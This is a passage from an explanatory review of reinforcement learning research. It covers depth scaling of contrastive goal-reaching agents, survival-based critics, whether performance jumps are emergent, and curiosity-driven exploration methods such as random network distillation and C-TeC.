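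In these mazes, the agent is better described as pursuing a goal while revising its estimate of where the goal is than as exploring. Its estimate is crude, however. Someone who has searched three of four rooms for their keys becomes more confident that the keys are in the fourth. Ruling out three rooms doesn't make the fourth look more promising to the agent, because goal similarity isn't a probability and doesn't have to add up to 1. The agent goes there only because the other rooms look worse. Its initial estimate can also be poor. If the goal had been inside one of the two patches, the agent would have searched nearly everywhere else first.

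## What deeper networks and more data change

A contrastive agent produces its own training data by acting, so simulator speed limits how much data it can learn from. Simulators have become much faster over the past few years. Researchers then found that bigger networks could make use of the extra data, which earlier attempts in reinforcement learning had mostly failed to show.

### Cheaper experience

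A graphics processor can simulate many copies of the same robot at once. Bortkiewicz and colleagues used this in JaxGCRL, a benchmark and code library that runs 1,024 copies of each environment in parallel. With a simulated four-legged robot called the ant, it runs about 16,500 steps per second on a single graphics processor, so 10 million steps take around ten minutes. The original code for contrastive RL was up to 22 times slower. Most of the benchmark's standard experiments, which last 50 million steps, finish in under an hour.

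More data alone did not solve the harder tasks. When Bortkiewicz and colleagues extended training to 300 million steps, the best agents succeeded in only about 40% of episodes in a large maze and in a task where the ant has to push a ball. More network updates per step improved results on a hard version of the puck-pushing task but worsened them on the three other tasks tested.

These networks had at most four layers. Wider and deeper ones generally did better, but the gains from depth levelled off in networks 1,024 units wide. Layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside each layer to a standard range, let the largest networks keep improving.

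### Sixteen times as deep

Wang and colleagues took the contrastive algorithm and the JaxGCRL tasks and increased the depth from 4 layers to 64, and in one maze to 1,024. Besides layer normalisation, they used Swish, a smooth alternative to the usual nonlinear function (ReLU), and residual connections, which add the output of each block of layers to its input:

hᵢ₊₁ = hᵢ + Fᵢ(hᵢ)

Here hᵢ is the vector that enters block i, and Fᵢ is what the block's four layers compute from it. If a block can't improve on its input, it can output roughly 0 and pass the input on unchanged, so extra blocks don't have to make the network worse. Agents without layer normalisation did much worse, and agents with ReLU gained less from depth.

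The actor and both of the critic's encoders had the same depth. Training lasted 100 to 400 million steps, and the main comparison used five seeds. The score is the average number of steps, out of 1,000, that the agent spends near its goal.

| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, block into bin | 38 | 219 | 5.7 |
| Arm, easy push | 308 | 762 | 2.5 |
| Arm, hard push | 171 | 410 | 2.4 |
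| Ant, U4 maze | 11.4 | 286 | 25 |
| Ant, U5 maze | 0.97 | 61 | 63 |
| Ant, big maze | 61 | 441 | 7.3 |
| Ant, hardest maze | 215 | 387 | 1.8 |
| Humanoid, open ground | 12.6 | 649 | 52 |
| Humanoid, U-maze | 3.2 | 159 | 50 |
| Humanoid, big maze | 0.06 | 59 | 1,051 |

The paper's abstract reports gains of 2 to 50 times, but the ratios range from 1.8 to 1,051. The largest ratio is so high because the baseline score was close to zero, and that agent still performs poorly, spending only 59 of 1,000 steps at its goal. The most impressive result is the humanoid on open ground, which went from barely reaching its target to spending most of the episode there.

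The 64-layer agents also beat five other algorithms that used networks of ordinary size on 8 of the 10 tasks. The exceptions were the two humanoid mazes, where soft actor-critic, trained on a sparse reward, learned faster and reached about the same final performance. In the humanoid U-maze, it needed 3 hours of computing, compared with 47 for the 64-layer contrastive agent.

### Falling, walking and vaulting

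Scores often jumped at a particular depth instead of rising steadily. Wang and colleagues call this the critical depth, and it ranged from 8 layers for the ant in the big maze to 64 for the humanoid in the U-maze.

The agents' behaviour also changed with depth. On open ground, humanoids with 4-layer networks fell or threw themselves toward the target, while those with 16 layers walked to it upright. In the U-maze, where a wall stands in the way, a 64-layer agent struggled and collapsed, while a 256-layer agent vaulted over the wall. Other agents sat on the wall and wriggled across. Wang and colleagues present falling, walking, collapsing and vaulting as one sequence, but the first two behaviours come from an easier task. The 64-layer agents also did not collapse in every episode, since they averaged 159 steps at the goal.

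D'Oleire Uquillas writes in *Self-supervision unlocks depth scaling in reinforcement learning*, an account for Princeton's AI Lab, that the humanoids catapult themselves over the wall to reach the goal faster than by walking around it. This fits the training objective, which takes no account of the wall and gives more weight to early arrivals. With γ = 0.99, an agent that arrives 100 steps sooner and stays has about 2.7 times the discounted occupancy of its goal. The objective therefore explains why an agent that can vault would do so, but not how it learned such a difficult movement from its own failed attempts. Wang and colleagues illustrate the vault with one episode and do not say how often it happens.

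Scores in the U-maze kept rising as depth increased to 1,024 layers. With 1,024 layers, the actor's loss exploded at the start of training, so the actor had 512 layers and only the critic's encoders had 1,024. One run with this setup took 134 hours, compared with about 3 hours for a 4-layer agent.

### Why depth helps

Deeper networks have more weights, but the number of weights is a poor explanation for the gains. Wang and colleagues found that 8 layers of 256 units outperformed 4 layers of up to 2,048 units in all three environments they tested. Making layers 8 times as wide gives 64 times as many weights between them, so the widest networks, with half as many layers, were roughly 32 times as large as the deeper ones.

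Another possibility is that deep networks do better only because they explore better and collect more useful data. To test this, Wang and colleagues trained three agents in parallel. One, the collector, acted in the environment and filled a replay buffer. The other two, one deep and one shallow, learned from that buffer and never added to it.

- With a deep collector, the deep learner did much better than the shallow one, although both had the same data.
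- With a shallow collector, both learners did poorly.

Depth therefore seems to help in two ways that reinforce each other. A deep network learns more from good data, and an agent that has learned more then collects better data. But the experiment may slightly favour the deep learner, because its mistakes probably resemble the deep collector's, so the buffer is more likely to include examples of what happens after them.

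The critic's scores give some idea of what deep networks learn. Wang and colleagues mapped the critic's score for each position in the U4 maze, where the ant must first walk away from the goal to get around a wall. The 4-layer critic gave high scores to positions close to the goal in a straight line, including some near the start on the wrong side of the wall, so an actor that follows these scores walks into the wall. The 64-layer critic's scores were highest around the goal and tapered off along the route through the maze.

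Straight-line distance is a good guide on open ground, which may be why a small network learns to rely on it. The actor faces the same difficulty, because it receives the goal as coordinates, and the straight line to them runs through the wall. When Swaminathan and colleagues gave the actor their direction and distance input instead and trained it on intermediate goals, success in the ant's big maze rose from 18.3% to 29.9% without extra layers. As in the pushing tasks, the critic had apparently learned more than the ordinary actor could use.

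Deep agents can also combine short trips into longer ones. In a modified U-maze, Wang and colleagues trained ants only on goals at most 3 units from the start, then tested them on goals up to 6 units away. Agents with 4 layers reached only the nearest test goal, 4 units away. Agents with 16 layers did moderately well, and those with 64 sometimes reached the farthest goal. Success on these longer trips is better evidence of a general ability to reach goals than a high score on familiar goals, although the result comes from one maze and three seeds.

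### Where depth does not help

Temporal-difference methods, the family that includes Q-learning, stopped improving at 4 layers and sometimes got worse with more. Wang and colleagues tested soft actor-critic with and without hindsight relabelling, and TD3, a similar algorithm, with relabelling. They suspect that contrastive RL benefits from depth because its critic is a classifier, and classification has also scaled well elsewhere in machine learning. But a simple imitation method that copies the actions leading to each relabelled goal also improved with depth on one arm task, so a contrastive loss isn't necessary for depth to help.

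Greater depth also mostly failed to help offline learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed dataset. As depth rose from 4 to 64 layers, contrastive agents got drastically worse in two of three environments and improved slightly in the third. This seems to conflict with the shared-buffer experiment, where deep learners did better on data they had not collected. One possible explanation, which Wang and colleagues do not test, is that a deep network may overfit a fixed dataset, whereas the shared buffer kept filling with fresh data from an improving agent.

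A shallow network can sometimes match a deeper one if its critic receives better information. *Three Steps at a Time* (Korniak, Dybek et al., 2026) changed the critic to score short sequences of actions instead of single ones. Three motor commands in a row reveal more about where a robot is heading than one command, which has little effect on where it ends up. Across the JaxGCRL locomotion and navigation tasks, sequences of three raised the time spent at the goal by 111% on average. In the ant's hardest maze, a 2-layer agent with action sequences matched a 16-layer agent without them.

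To check their explanation, Korniak and colleagues measured how often the critic identified the true future state in a batch. Compared with giving it the state alone, adding one action raised its accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points, and adding 30 raised it by about 9.5. But agents did best on that task with sequences of about five actions and almost always failed with 30, because the actor could not learn to produce such long sequences. Online agents also had to carry out the whole sequence before choosing again. If they chose at every step, they did worse than ordinary contrastive agents, so better information can't be the whole explanation for online agents.

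Existing deep networks may not use their layers efficiently either. *ANCRe* (2026) reran Wang and colleagues' set-up with 16 and 64 layers, learning which layers to connect instead of using standard residual connections, and concluded that standard residual networks underuse their added depth.

### Predicting when the agent will arrive

The InfoNCE loss pushes away all the false states in a batch, even any that are very similar to the true one or lie just beyond it on the same route. In *Survival Reinforcement Learning*, Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues (2026) argue that this spreads representations too evenly and destroys the structure an agent needs for long routes.

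Their critic uses a method from the statistics of survival times to predict when the agent will reach the goal. For each future step, it estimates a hazard, the probability that the agent arrives at that step if it has not arrived already. Suppose the hazards for the first three steps are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.25. The probability of not having arrived is then 0.9 after one step, 0.72 after two and 0.54 after three, and the probability of arriving on the third step is 0.72 × 0.25 = 0.18.

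Training makes the recorded outcomes as probable as possible. A trajectory that reaches its relabelled goal on the third step contributes log 0.18. One that stops after three steps without reaching it contributes log 0.54, since all it shows is that the trip takes longer than that. The value of an action is the expected discounted waiting time, with a minus sign:

Q(s, a) = −Σₜ γᵗ × P(not yet arrived after step t)

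Minimising only the waiting time does not train an agent to stop at the goal. With a 32-layer network, the humanoid reached its target in every episode, but it lunged at full speed and fell on arrival. The robot arm hit its cube so hard that the cube slid past the target. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues therefore count an arrival only once the agent has stayed at the goal for k steps in a row. They set k to 1 for ants, 20 for some arm tasks and 32 for humanoids.

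They also prove that the average time at the goal over an episode of H steps is at least

(1 − p) × (H − average arrival time)

where p is the highest probability, at any step after arrival, that the agent is outside the goal region. For the humanoid, k = 32 lowered p from nearly 1 to about 0.43. If it takes 150 steps to arrive, the bound is 0.57 × 850 = 485 steps, which is close to the roughly 500 that these agents achieved.

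Survival agents with up to 32 layers clearly beat contrastive agents with up to 64 layers on 7 of 12 tasks. The paper reports gains of 2 to 8 times on long routes with stable robots. In the standard ant mazes, survival agents spent about 800 of 1,000 steps at the goal. When the researchers made the big maze four times as large and trained the agents for a billion steps, survival agents succeeded in over 80% of episodes and contrastive agents in under 30%.

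These results don't show that the contrastive loss was the problem. The survival agent's standard settings use γ = 0.999, which gives a horizon of about 1,000 steps, while the contrastive agent uses 0.99, which gives about 100. The longer horizon alone could help in a large maze. Unlike the contrastive critic, the survival method also needs a person to specify how close to the goal counts as reaching it.

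### Distances that measure time

Bohlinger and Peters (2026), in *ChronoSRL*, add an explicit measure of time to the survival critic. If the agent took τ steps to reach a goal, training sets the distance between the vector for the state and action and the vector for the goal to

d = −τ × ln γ

With γ = 0.999, a goal 200 steps away should be at distance 0.2, and one 1,000 steps away at distance 1. Training pushes goals the agent didn't reach, and unrelated goals from other trajectories, to a distance of at least 1. In the ant's hardest maze, the resulting distances had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the number of steps the agent still needed.

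The distance alone is a poor basis for choosing actions because its formula uses only successful trips. Suppose two actions both lead to the goal in 200 steps when they work, but one works 90% of the time and the other 10%. Both have distance 0.2, but their expected discounted waiting times, counting up to 1,000 steps, are 226 and 587. ChronoSRL therefore chooses actions using predicted arrival times and a separate prediction of how long the agent will stay at the goal. An agent that only minimised the distance hardly learned.

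Bohlinger and Peters trained all the rival methods with four seeds and depths from 1 to 64 layers. The table shows how often agents with 8 layers reached the goal at least once.

| Method | Ant, U4 maze | Ant, U5 maze | Ant, big maze | Ant, hardest maze | Humanoid, open ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 67% | 39% | 81% | 41% | 93% |
| Contrastive with action sequences | 66% | 56% | 92% | 70% | 94% |
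| Survival | 85% | 50% | 88% | 34% | 94% |
| ChronoSRL | 99% | 99% | 98% | 99% | 94% |

In the ant mazes, ChronoSRL with 4 layers learned faster than any rival with up to 64 layers, and took 1.8 hours instead of 8 to 9. But all runs lasted 100 million steps, and Wang and colleagues had used two to four times as many for the hardest mazes, so deep contrastive agents may not have reached their best performance.

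The measure of time contributed less than the paper's title suggests. In the hardest maze, removing it lowered the average score over training from 682 to 647, while replacing pairs of actions with single ones lowered the score to 486. For the humanoid, the prediction of time spent at the goal mattered most. Removing it lowered the score from 541 to 286, because the robot overshot the goal and fell.

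The two survival papers report conflicting results for robot arms. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues report about 800 steps at the goal on the easy pushing task. In Bohlinger and Peters' runs, both their own method and the earlier survival method stayed below 100 steps, while contrastive agents reached several hundred. Bohlinger and Peters used the published arm settings, so something else in the two set-ups must differ. They attribute the two methods' failure to the useless relabelled successes described earlier.

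The way layers are counted also complicates the comparison of depths. Bohlinger and Peters point out that the earlier survival method's encoders have only half the reported depth. But the encoders' outputs then pass through a further prediction network, so a critic described as 32 layers deep seems to have about 48 layers in sequence.

More realistic robots exposed other limits. Bohlinger and Peters trained a simulated Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot, for 500 million steps, which would take about 116 days on one real robot. Of the four methods, only ChronoSRL learned to hold a commanded speed, but it was less accurate than PPO with a hand-written reward. The contrastive agents learned to fall in the commanded direction. ChronoSRL at first walked backwards to its targets because nothing in the goal ruled this out, and the researchers had to add a penalty for walking backwards.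 All the methods also needed a built-in trotting motion to get started.

### Are the jumps emergent?

Wang and colleagues describe the new behaviours as emergent, a word researchers also use for abilities that seem to appear suddenly in language models above a certain size. The way an ability is scored can make it seem to jump. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a simple example in which an ability improves smoothly with size, but its score jumps from 0 to 1 because it only records whether the ability has passed a threshold.

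Time at the goal has a threshold, because a robot just outside the goal region scores the same as one that never moved. Suppose humanoids controlled by networks with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 layers stopped on average 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 metres from the target. If the goal region extended half a metre from the target, the first four would score about 0 and the last would score highly, even though each doubling of depth brought the humanoid one metre closer.

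Some of the sudden jumps in language models' performance remain when the metric is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replaced right-or-wrong marks with continuous measures, such as the probability a model gives to the correct answer. Performance still improved suddenly once the training loss fell below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also rejects the claim that the jumps vanish under a different metric.

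At least some of the jump in robots' performance with depth depends on the metric. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, humanoids walked upright only with 16 or more layers, but Bohlinger and Peters' 8-layer contrastive humanoids touched the target in 93% of episodes. In the survival experiments with k = 1, the humanoid's success rate rose from under 40% at 4 layers to 100% at 32, while its time at the goal stayed near zero. A plot of average distance from the goal against depth would be more informative, but Wang and colleagues do not provide one.

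Using too few seeds can also create an apparent threshold. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on addition with hundreds of seeds per size. The models either learned to add longer numbers than they had practised on or largely failed to. As size increased, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. Successful and failed runs remained distinct under a continuous metric. Success did require a minimum size, but this was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

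If the same holds for robots, five seeds are too few to locate a critical depth. At a depth where 30% of runs succeed, all five would fail about one time in six, and that depth would appear not to work. Five seeds are enough to compare the extremes for the humanoid on open ground, where the averages were 12.6 and 649 steps with little variation between runs. They support few conclusions about the humanoid's big maze. The 64-layer average there was 59, and the reported margin of 21, if it is a standard error, implies a standard deviation of about 47, so some runs may have learned the task while others did not.

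The choice of depths also affects how sudden the improvement looks. Wang and colleagues doubled the depth each time, so a critical depth of 64 means only that the change came somewhere after 32. Their blocks of four layers would have allowed seven depths in between. Even steady growth can look sudden when depth doubles. If every layer added 10 steps at the goal, the scores at 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 layers would be 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640. Bohlinger and Peters added depths of 1 and 2 layers but none between the doublings, so their extra runs do not show where the change came or whether it was sudden.

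The critical depth also depends on the learning method. On the easy pushing task, Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues' survival agent did as well with 4 layers as a contrastive agent with 16. "Emergent" is a fair description if it means that deep agents learn behaviours that shallow ones did not learn under the same training, but the evidence doesn't show that these behaviours need a particular number of layers.

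Exploration, at least, does not require a deep network. Liu and colleagues' robot arm found its hard goals with two hidden layers, and Bastankhah and colleagues' simplified agent explored without any neural network. These results are compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that agents with shallow networks collect poor data, because the robots in that study were harder to control. A humanoid that can't stay on its feet will see little of a maze, even if its critic correctly identifies where to explore next.

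## Curiosity as a training objective

A curious agent gets a high reward for finding anything new or hard to predict, whereas the hard-goal agents look for something specific. The reward usually falls as the agent gets used to what it has found. Researchers often add this reward to a task reward to help an agent come across the task while exploring. In reward-free training, there is no task reward, so the agent learns from the curiosity reward alone.

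### Ways to measure novelty

Suppose an agent in state s takes action a and arrives in state s′. The table lists the main rewards it might compute for that step, omitting scaling constants. The last column describes an agent facing a television that shows random noise.

| Form of curiosity | Reward for the step | In front of the television |
|---|---|---|
| Visit counts | 1/√N(s′) | Stays high, since nearly every picture is new |
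| Prediction error | ‖ŝ′ − s′‖² | Stays high, since no model can predict noise |
| Random network distillation | ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖² | Falls if the pictures repeat |
| Disagreement | Variance of ŝ′ across several models | Falls as the models settle on the same average |
| Information gain | H(belief before) − H(belief after) | Falls to 0 |
| Learning progress | Error before an update − error after it | Falls to 0 in theory |
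| State entropy | −log p(s′) | Stays high |

Here N(s′) is the number of visits to s′ so far, ŝ′ is a model's prediction of the next state, H is entropy, and p(s′) is the agent's estimate of how often it visits s′.

Counting works well in a small maze. The first visit to a cell gives a reward of 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth, 2023) also describes a stricter "salesman reward", which gives 1 for the first visit and nothing afterwards. An agent with a camera rarely sees exactly the same state twice, so researchers replace the counts with pseudo-counts, which estimate how often it has seen something similar. The entropy reward also favours rare states, to spread visits evenly. A state that takes up half the agent's time gets a reward of 1 bit, and one that takes up a twentieth gets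 4.3 bits.

Prediction error has a weakness when the states are images. An agent watching leaves in a breeze would never learn to predict them, so it would stay curious about them forever. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, therefore had their agent predict a vector of features φ instead of the picture:

r = (η/2) × ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

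where η is a scaling constant. To learn the features, a network looks at two successive states and guesses which action came between them. The leaves don't help with the guess, so the network can ignore them. With this reward alone, the agent got through a large part of the first level of Super Mario Bros. It also learned to walk along the corridors of the game Doom without bumping into walls.

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method that gives the agent an artificial prediction problem. A network f with fixed random weights turns each state into a vector, and a second network, f̂, learns from the agent's experience to produce the same vectors. f̂ becomes accurate for the kinds of state the agent has often visited and stays inaccurate for new ones. Because the correct output for a given state never changes, randomness in the environment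 doesn't make the problem harder.

Disagreement and information gain are meant to reward an agent for encountering things it can still learn about, without rewarding it for randomness. Suppose a television shows 0 or 1 with equal probability. A single model minimises its expected squared error by predicting 0.5, and its error then stays at 0.25 however long it trains. But if five models all learn to predict 0.5, the variance of their predictions is 0, so the disagreement reward is also 0.

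To compute information gain, the agent needs beliefs about how its world works. Suppose it starts out thinking that a step right from cell B is equally likely to be reliable (working 90% of the time) or unreliable (working 10% of the time). Its first attempt yields 0.53 bits on average and its second 0.21. Once it is sure of the odds, further attempts yield nothing, although it still can't predict whether the next one will work. In *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) proved that rewards of this kind fade to zero as the agent becomes certain of its environment's dynamics. The practical drawback is that a large neural network can only approximate such beliefs.

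### Fifty-four environments without a reward

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on prediction error alone in 54 simulated environments. These were 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros, Pong with a curiosity-trained agent on each side, two mazes and two robot tasks. They recorded the game scores but did not train the agents on them.

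Agents using Pathak and colleagues' features outscored a random agent in 75% of the Atari games. Agents using features from a random, frozen network did nearly as well, outscoring it in 70%. A random agent is easy to beat, and in a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents scored lower than it did. The best results were impressive for the time. The Mario agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses, and a four-legged robot learned something like walking.

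OpenAI's *reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards* describes a curiosity-driven Pong agent that prolonged its games against the built-in opponent instead of trying to win. A curiosity-driven bowling agent played better than agents trained directly on a simplified version of the score, probably because the scoreboard flashed unpredictably after a strike.

Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity does well in games because designers put new things along the route to success. The high scores therefore reflect the design of the games as well as the ability of the agents, and one shouldn't expect novelty to lead to success as reliably in environments that nobody designed to be interesting.

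The agents also tended to stay alive, although they received no penalty for dying. Most experiments end an episode when the character dies, which can reveal the task to the agent. In Breakout, for instance, a reward of 1 for every step alive is enough to produce a high score. The researchers hid the ends of episodes from their agents, so dying only returned them to the start of the game. An agent knows the start best, so it earns less curiosity reward there. If it earns 0.1 per step on familiar ground and 1 per step in the newest part it has reached, and the way back takes 20 steps, each death reduces its total reward by 18.

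When episodes do end early, it is less clear why an agent learns a behaviour. In *Is Curiosity All You Need?*, Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2021) stopped an episode whenever their simulated humanoid was about to fall. Its curiosity reward was never negative, so longer episodes gave more total reward, and it spent roughly its first 2,000 episodes learning to balance. It could have learned this because of curiosity or just because of the stopping rule.

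Agents that avoid death can still take risks. In the distillation experiments, Burda and colleagues noticed that once agents had collected all the points they knew how to get, they would jump back and forth over a moving skull or step between laser gates. The researchers think these moments stay novel because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience.

### The noisy television

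In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues also tested a well-known thought experiment by putting a television in a maze of nine rooms and giving the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Besides its curiosity reward, the agent received 1 point for reaching the farthest room. Without the television, curious agents typically learned to get there every time, and agents without curiosity never did. With the television, learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the room consistently.

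Pathak and colleagues' features help little here. They filter out whatever is unrelated to the agent's actions, but they keep a change of channel because it shows that the agent has just pressed the button.

The large-scale study found no such trap in ordinary games, but the distillation experiments did, because Burda and colleagues used a controller that sometimes repeated the previous action. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next state kept shuttling between two rooms, because near a doorway it couldn't predict whether the next step would take it through. It averaged 400 points, compared with 8,152 for an agent using random network distillation. Both agents also trained on the game's score. Without the score, distillation agents still consistently found more than half of the first level's 24 rooms, and one run found 21.

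OpenAI's claim that the distillation method is immune to the noisy television seems too strong. Randomness in what happens next doesn't affect the method, but a screen that keeps showing new pictures keeps producing inputs on which f̂ has never trained. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) describes a failure of this kind, in which a steady supply of new inputs kept a predictor's error high in the noisy part of a grid.

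In 1991, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding agents for learning progress. This should stop noise from distracting them, because an agent can't get better at predicting noise. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) builds a new method on this argument, but notes that robust exploration around such distractions is still an open problem.

In practice, learning progress is difficult to measure. Suppose a model predicts 0.5 for the random 0-or-1 television, sees a 1 and raises its prediction to 0.6. Its squared error on that observation falls from 0.25 to 0.16, which looks like progress of 0.09 even though there was nothing to learn. In the experiments in *Curiosity-Critic*, an agent rewarded for one-step improvements finished with an average model error of 2.94, while an agent that moved at random finished with 2.35. *Curiosity-Critic* attributes this result to comparing errors on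 a single observation, so it is stronger evidence against this way of measuring progress than against rewarding progress in general.

### Rewarding an unpredictable future

Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, obtain a curiosity reward from the contrastive critic described earlier. The critic trains as before (using InfoNCE), but the agent has no goal. Their method, C-TeC, rewards it for states and actions whose futures the critic predicts poorly:

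r(s, a) = −f(s, a, s_f) = ‖φ(s, a) − ψ(s_f)‖

Here s_f is the true future state, and its ideal score is again log p(s_f | s, a) − log p(s_f), where p(s_f) is how common the state is among all the recorded futures. Reversing the sign and averaging over the futures that follow s and a gives

E[r] = −E[ log ( p(s_f | s, a) / p(s_f) ) ] = −KL( p(future | s, a) ‖ p(future) )

The logarithm of the ratio then splits into two terms:

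E[r] = H(future | s, a) + E[ log p(s_f) ]

Mohamed and colleagues call the first term surprise and the second familiarity. Surprise is high when many different futures could follow. Familiarity is never above 0, and is closest to 0 when those futures are common in the replay buffer. If half the future states in the buffer are cell A, a quarter are B and a quarter are C, the rewards in bits are as follows.

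| What follows the action | Surprise | Familiarity | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Always C | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| A or B, equally often | 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| A half the time, B or C a quarter each | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |

The reward is highest when the future after an action looks like the buffer as a whole. A certain trip to the rarer cell C earns less than a certain trip to A, which is the opposite of what a count-based reward would pay. Averaged over the agent's behaviour, the KL term is the mutual information between what the agent does now and where it ends up later. Training pushes the agent to lower this quantity while the critic learns to predict the future as well as it can. (Empowerment, by contrast, rewards a strong link between an agent's choices and its future.)

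The formula alone doesn't explain why the agent explores. An agent that had never left A would have only A in its buffer, and could earn the maximum of 0 by staying there. Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge that their theory allows such dead ends but say these don't occur in practice, partly because the agent begins by acting at random.

The critic's mistakes probably matter too. It can't yet recognise what follows an unfamiliar action, which raises the reward for that action until the critic learns to. As with the hard-goal agents, exploration in the experiments was poor when a single network replaced the critic's two separate vectors, and much worse when the vectors were not scaled to length 1.

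The formula does explain why noise doesn't attract the agent. Let each state consist of a position x and a television picture n that is drawn afresh at every step and depends only on the position. The ratio inside the logarithm becomes

[ p(x | s, a) × p(n | x) ] / [ p(x) × p(n | x) ] = p(x | s, a) / p(x)

If a television with 8 bits of randomness is always in view, it adds 8 bits to the surprise and takes 8 bits from the familiarity, so the two effects cancel out. A real critic produces the same result more simply, because representing the noise doesn't help it identify the true future. In a test on a 256 by 256 grid with a noisy region, the C-TeC agent still covered the whole grid.

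The cancellation doesn't apply to randomness in the agent's own movements. For example, a slippery floor makes the agent's later positions harder to predict, so it can raise the reward.

### How much ground the agent covers

To measure exploration, Mohamed and colleagues divided space into small cells and counted how many the agent visited. In the robot-arm task, they counted how many the cube visited instead. The last column gives the result for an older method that rewards the agent when a model of the environment makes prediction errors.

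| Task | C-TeC, 30 million steps | C-TeC, 50 million | C-TeC, 500 million | Model-based curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, hardest maze | 1,119 | 1,916 | 2,500 | 849 |
| Humanoid, U-maze | 102 | 143 | 230 | 31 |
| Arm, cube positions | 31,150 | 40,000 | 135,000 | 35,000 |

C-TeC also covered more than random network distillation, Pathak and colleagues' method and an entropy-based method in tests on an ant, a humanoid and an arm, with five seeds each. The method from *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance* (2025), which rewards states many steps away from everything the agent has seen in the current episode, came closest. The two were about equal in the ant's hardest maze. C-TeC did better with the humanoid, though its results varied more, and worse with the arm.

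In Craftax-Classic, a survival game in which players gather materials, make tools and fight enemies, the C-TeC agent unlocked more achievements than agents using distillation, Pathak and colleagues' method or a count-like bonus. It also clearly beat the temporal-distance method in Crafter, a similar game. The researchers suggest that C-TeC does well in such games because it uses the range of futures a state opens up, whereas the temporal-distance method uses where the agent has been.

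In a toy example with a small tree of states, attempts to move on from a certain fork failed 90% of the time. The C-TeC agent stayed at the fork, from which it could still reach several places, while the temporal-distance agent went to the deepest point and stayed there. This may not explain the Craftax result, because the critic there used a discount of 0.3 and so accounted for only the next step or two.

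The C-TeC humanoid learned to escape the U-maze by jumping over the wall, which none of the other exploration methods discovered. Its actor had only two hidden layers, while Wang and colleagues' humanoid used a 256-layer network to vault over a similar wall. The comparison is loose because a curious agent doesn't have to reach a specific place, but it suggests that a small network can learn such a jump if its reward leads the agent to enough different places.

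### What a curious agent wants

A curious agent's target changes as it learns. Groth and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm on prediction error alone for 100,000 episodes, in a workspace containing two cubes. At first it pushed both cubes around. After about 15,000 episodes it preferred the red one, and by 25,000 it could lift a cube reliably. From about 40,000 it carried cubes out of the workspace, at 70,000 it was balancing them on their edges and corners, and after 80,000 it began to move both at once. This timeline comes from a single run, though the researchers say that varied, recognisable behaviours emerged consistently.

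At any one moment the arm looks goal-directed. Around episode 25,000, an observer could have predicted its movements fairly well by assuming it wanted to lift the red cube. The goal didn't last, because the reward function changes every time the prediction model learns something. The policy also trains on stored steps with slightly outdated rewards, so it learns to seek outcomes that were surprising a little earlier.

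Over a lifetime, the same behaviour can look like the pursuit of one fixed goal. Creus Castanyer and colleagues achieve this by adding the visit counts to what the agent observes. An agent in B that has visited A five times and C never should go right to C, but should go left to A if the counts are swapped. The reward then depends on position and counts by a fixed rule, and lifting a cube or turning left is a step towards having seen everything. Caron and colleagues do much the same by treating the agent's beliefs about its world as part of its state.

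However, most curious agents can't observe their own visit counts. An agent that observes only "B" can't tell which neighbour it has visited less, so it can't plan to go there. Creus Castanyer and colleagues found that giving agents the counts, or a summary of them, improved exploration with several kinds of novelty reward. This is good evidence that ordinary curious agents pursue the lifetime goal badly.

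An ordinary curious agent doesn't seek novelty once training stops. A frozen copy of the arm's policy from episode 90,000 would keep moving cubes around however familiar this became, because its fixed weights don't track what is new. Curiosity is part of the training process, which takes the policy through a series of temporary goals. These goals are real enough to be useful. Groth and colleagues saved copies of the policy during training and used them as ready-made skills for new tasks, which worked about as well as a hand-designed sequence of practice tasks.

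The forms of curiosity also differ in whether they end. An agent rewarded for information gain eventually runs out of things to learn, and its reward then no longer favours one action over another. Under strong simplifying assumptions, Mohamed and colleagues found that C-TeC has no stable resting point that an agent would easily reach, so the places the agent visits should keep shifting throughout training.

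### More experience, larger networks and language models

Curious agents benefit from more experience. In the table above, training for about 17 times as many steps roughly doubled C-TeC's coverage in the two mazes and quadrupled it for the arm. In the large-scale study, the Mario agent explored much further with 2,048 copies of the game running in parallel than with 128. The two runs were compared at equal numbers of network updates, so the larger one had also collected far more gameplay.

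Scaling up training can make the novelty reward fade sooner, because the agent learns faster. To prevent this, Burda and colleagues kept the predictor's batches the same size when they increased the number of parallel games from 32 to as many as 1,024. The policy then had time to find the new rooms while they still earned a novelty reward.

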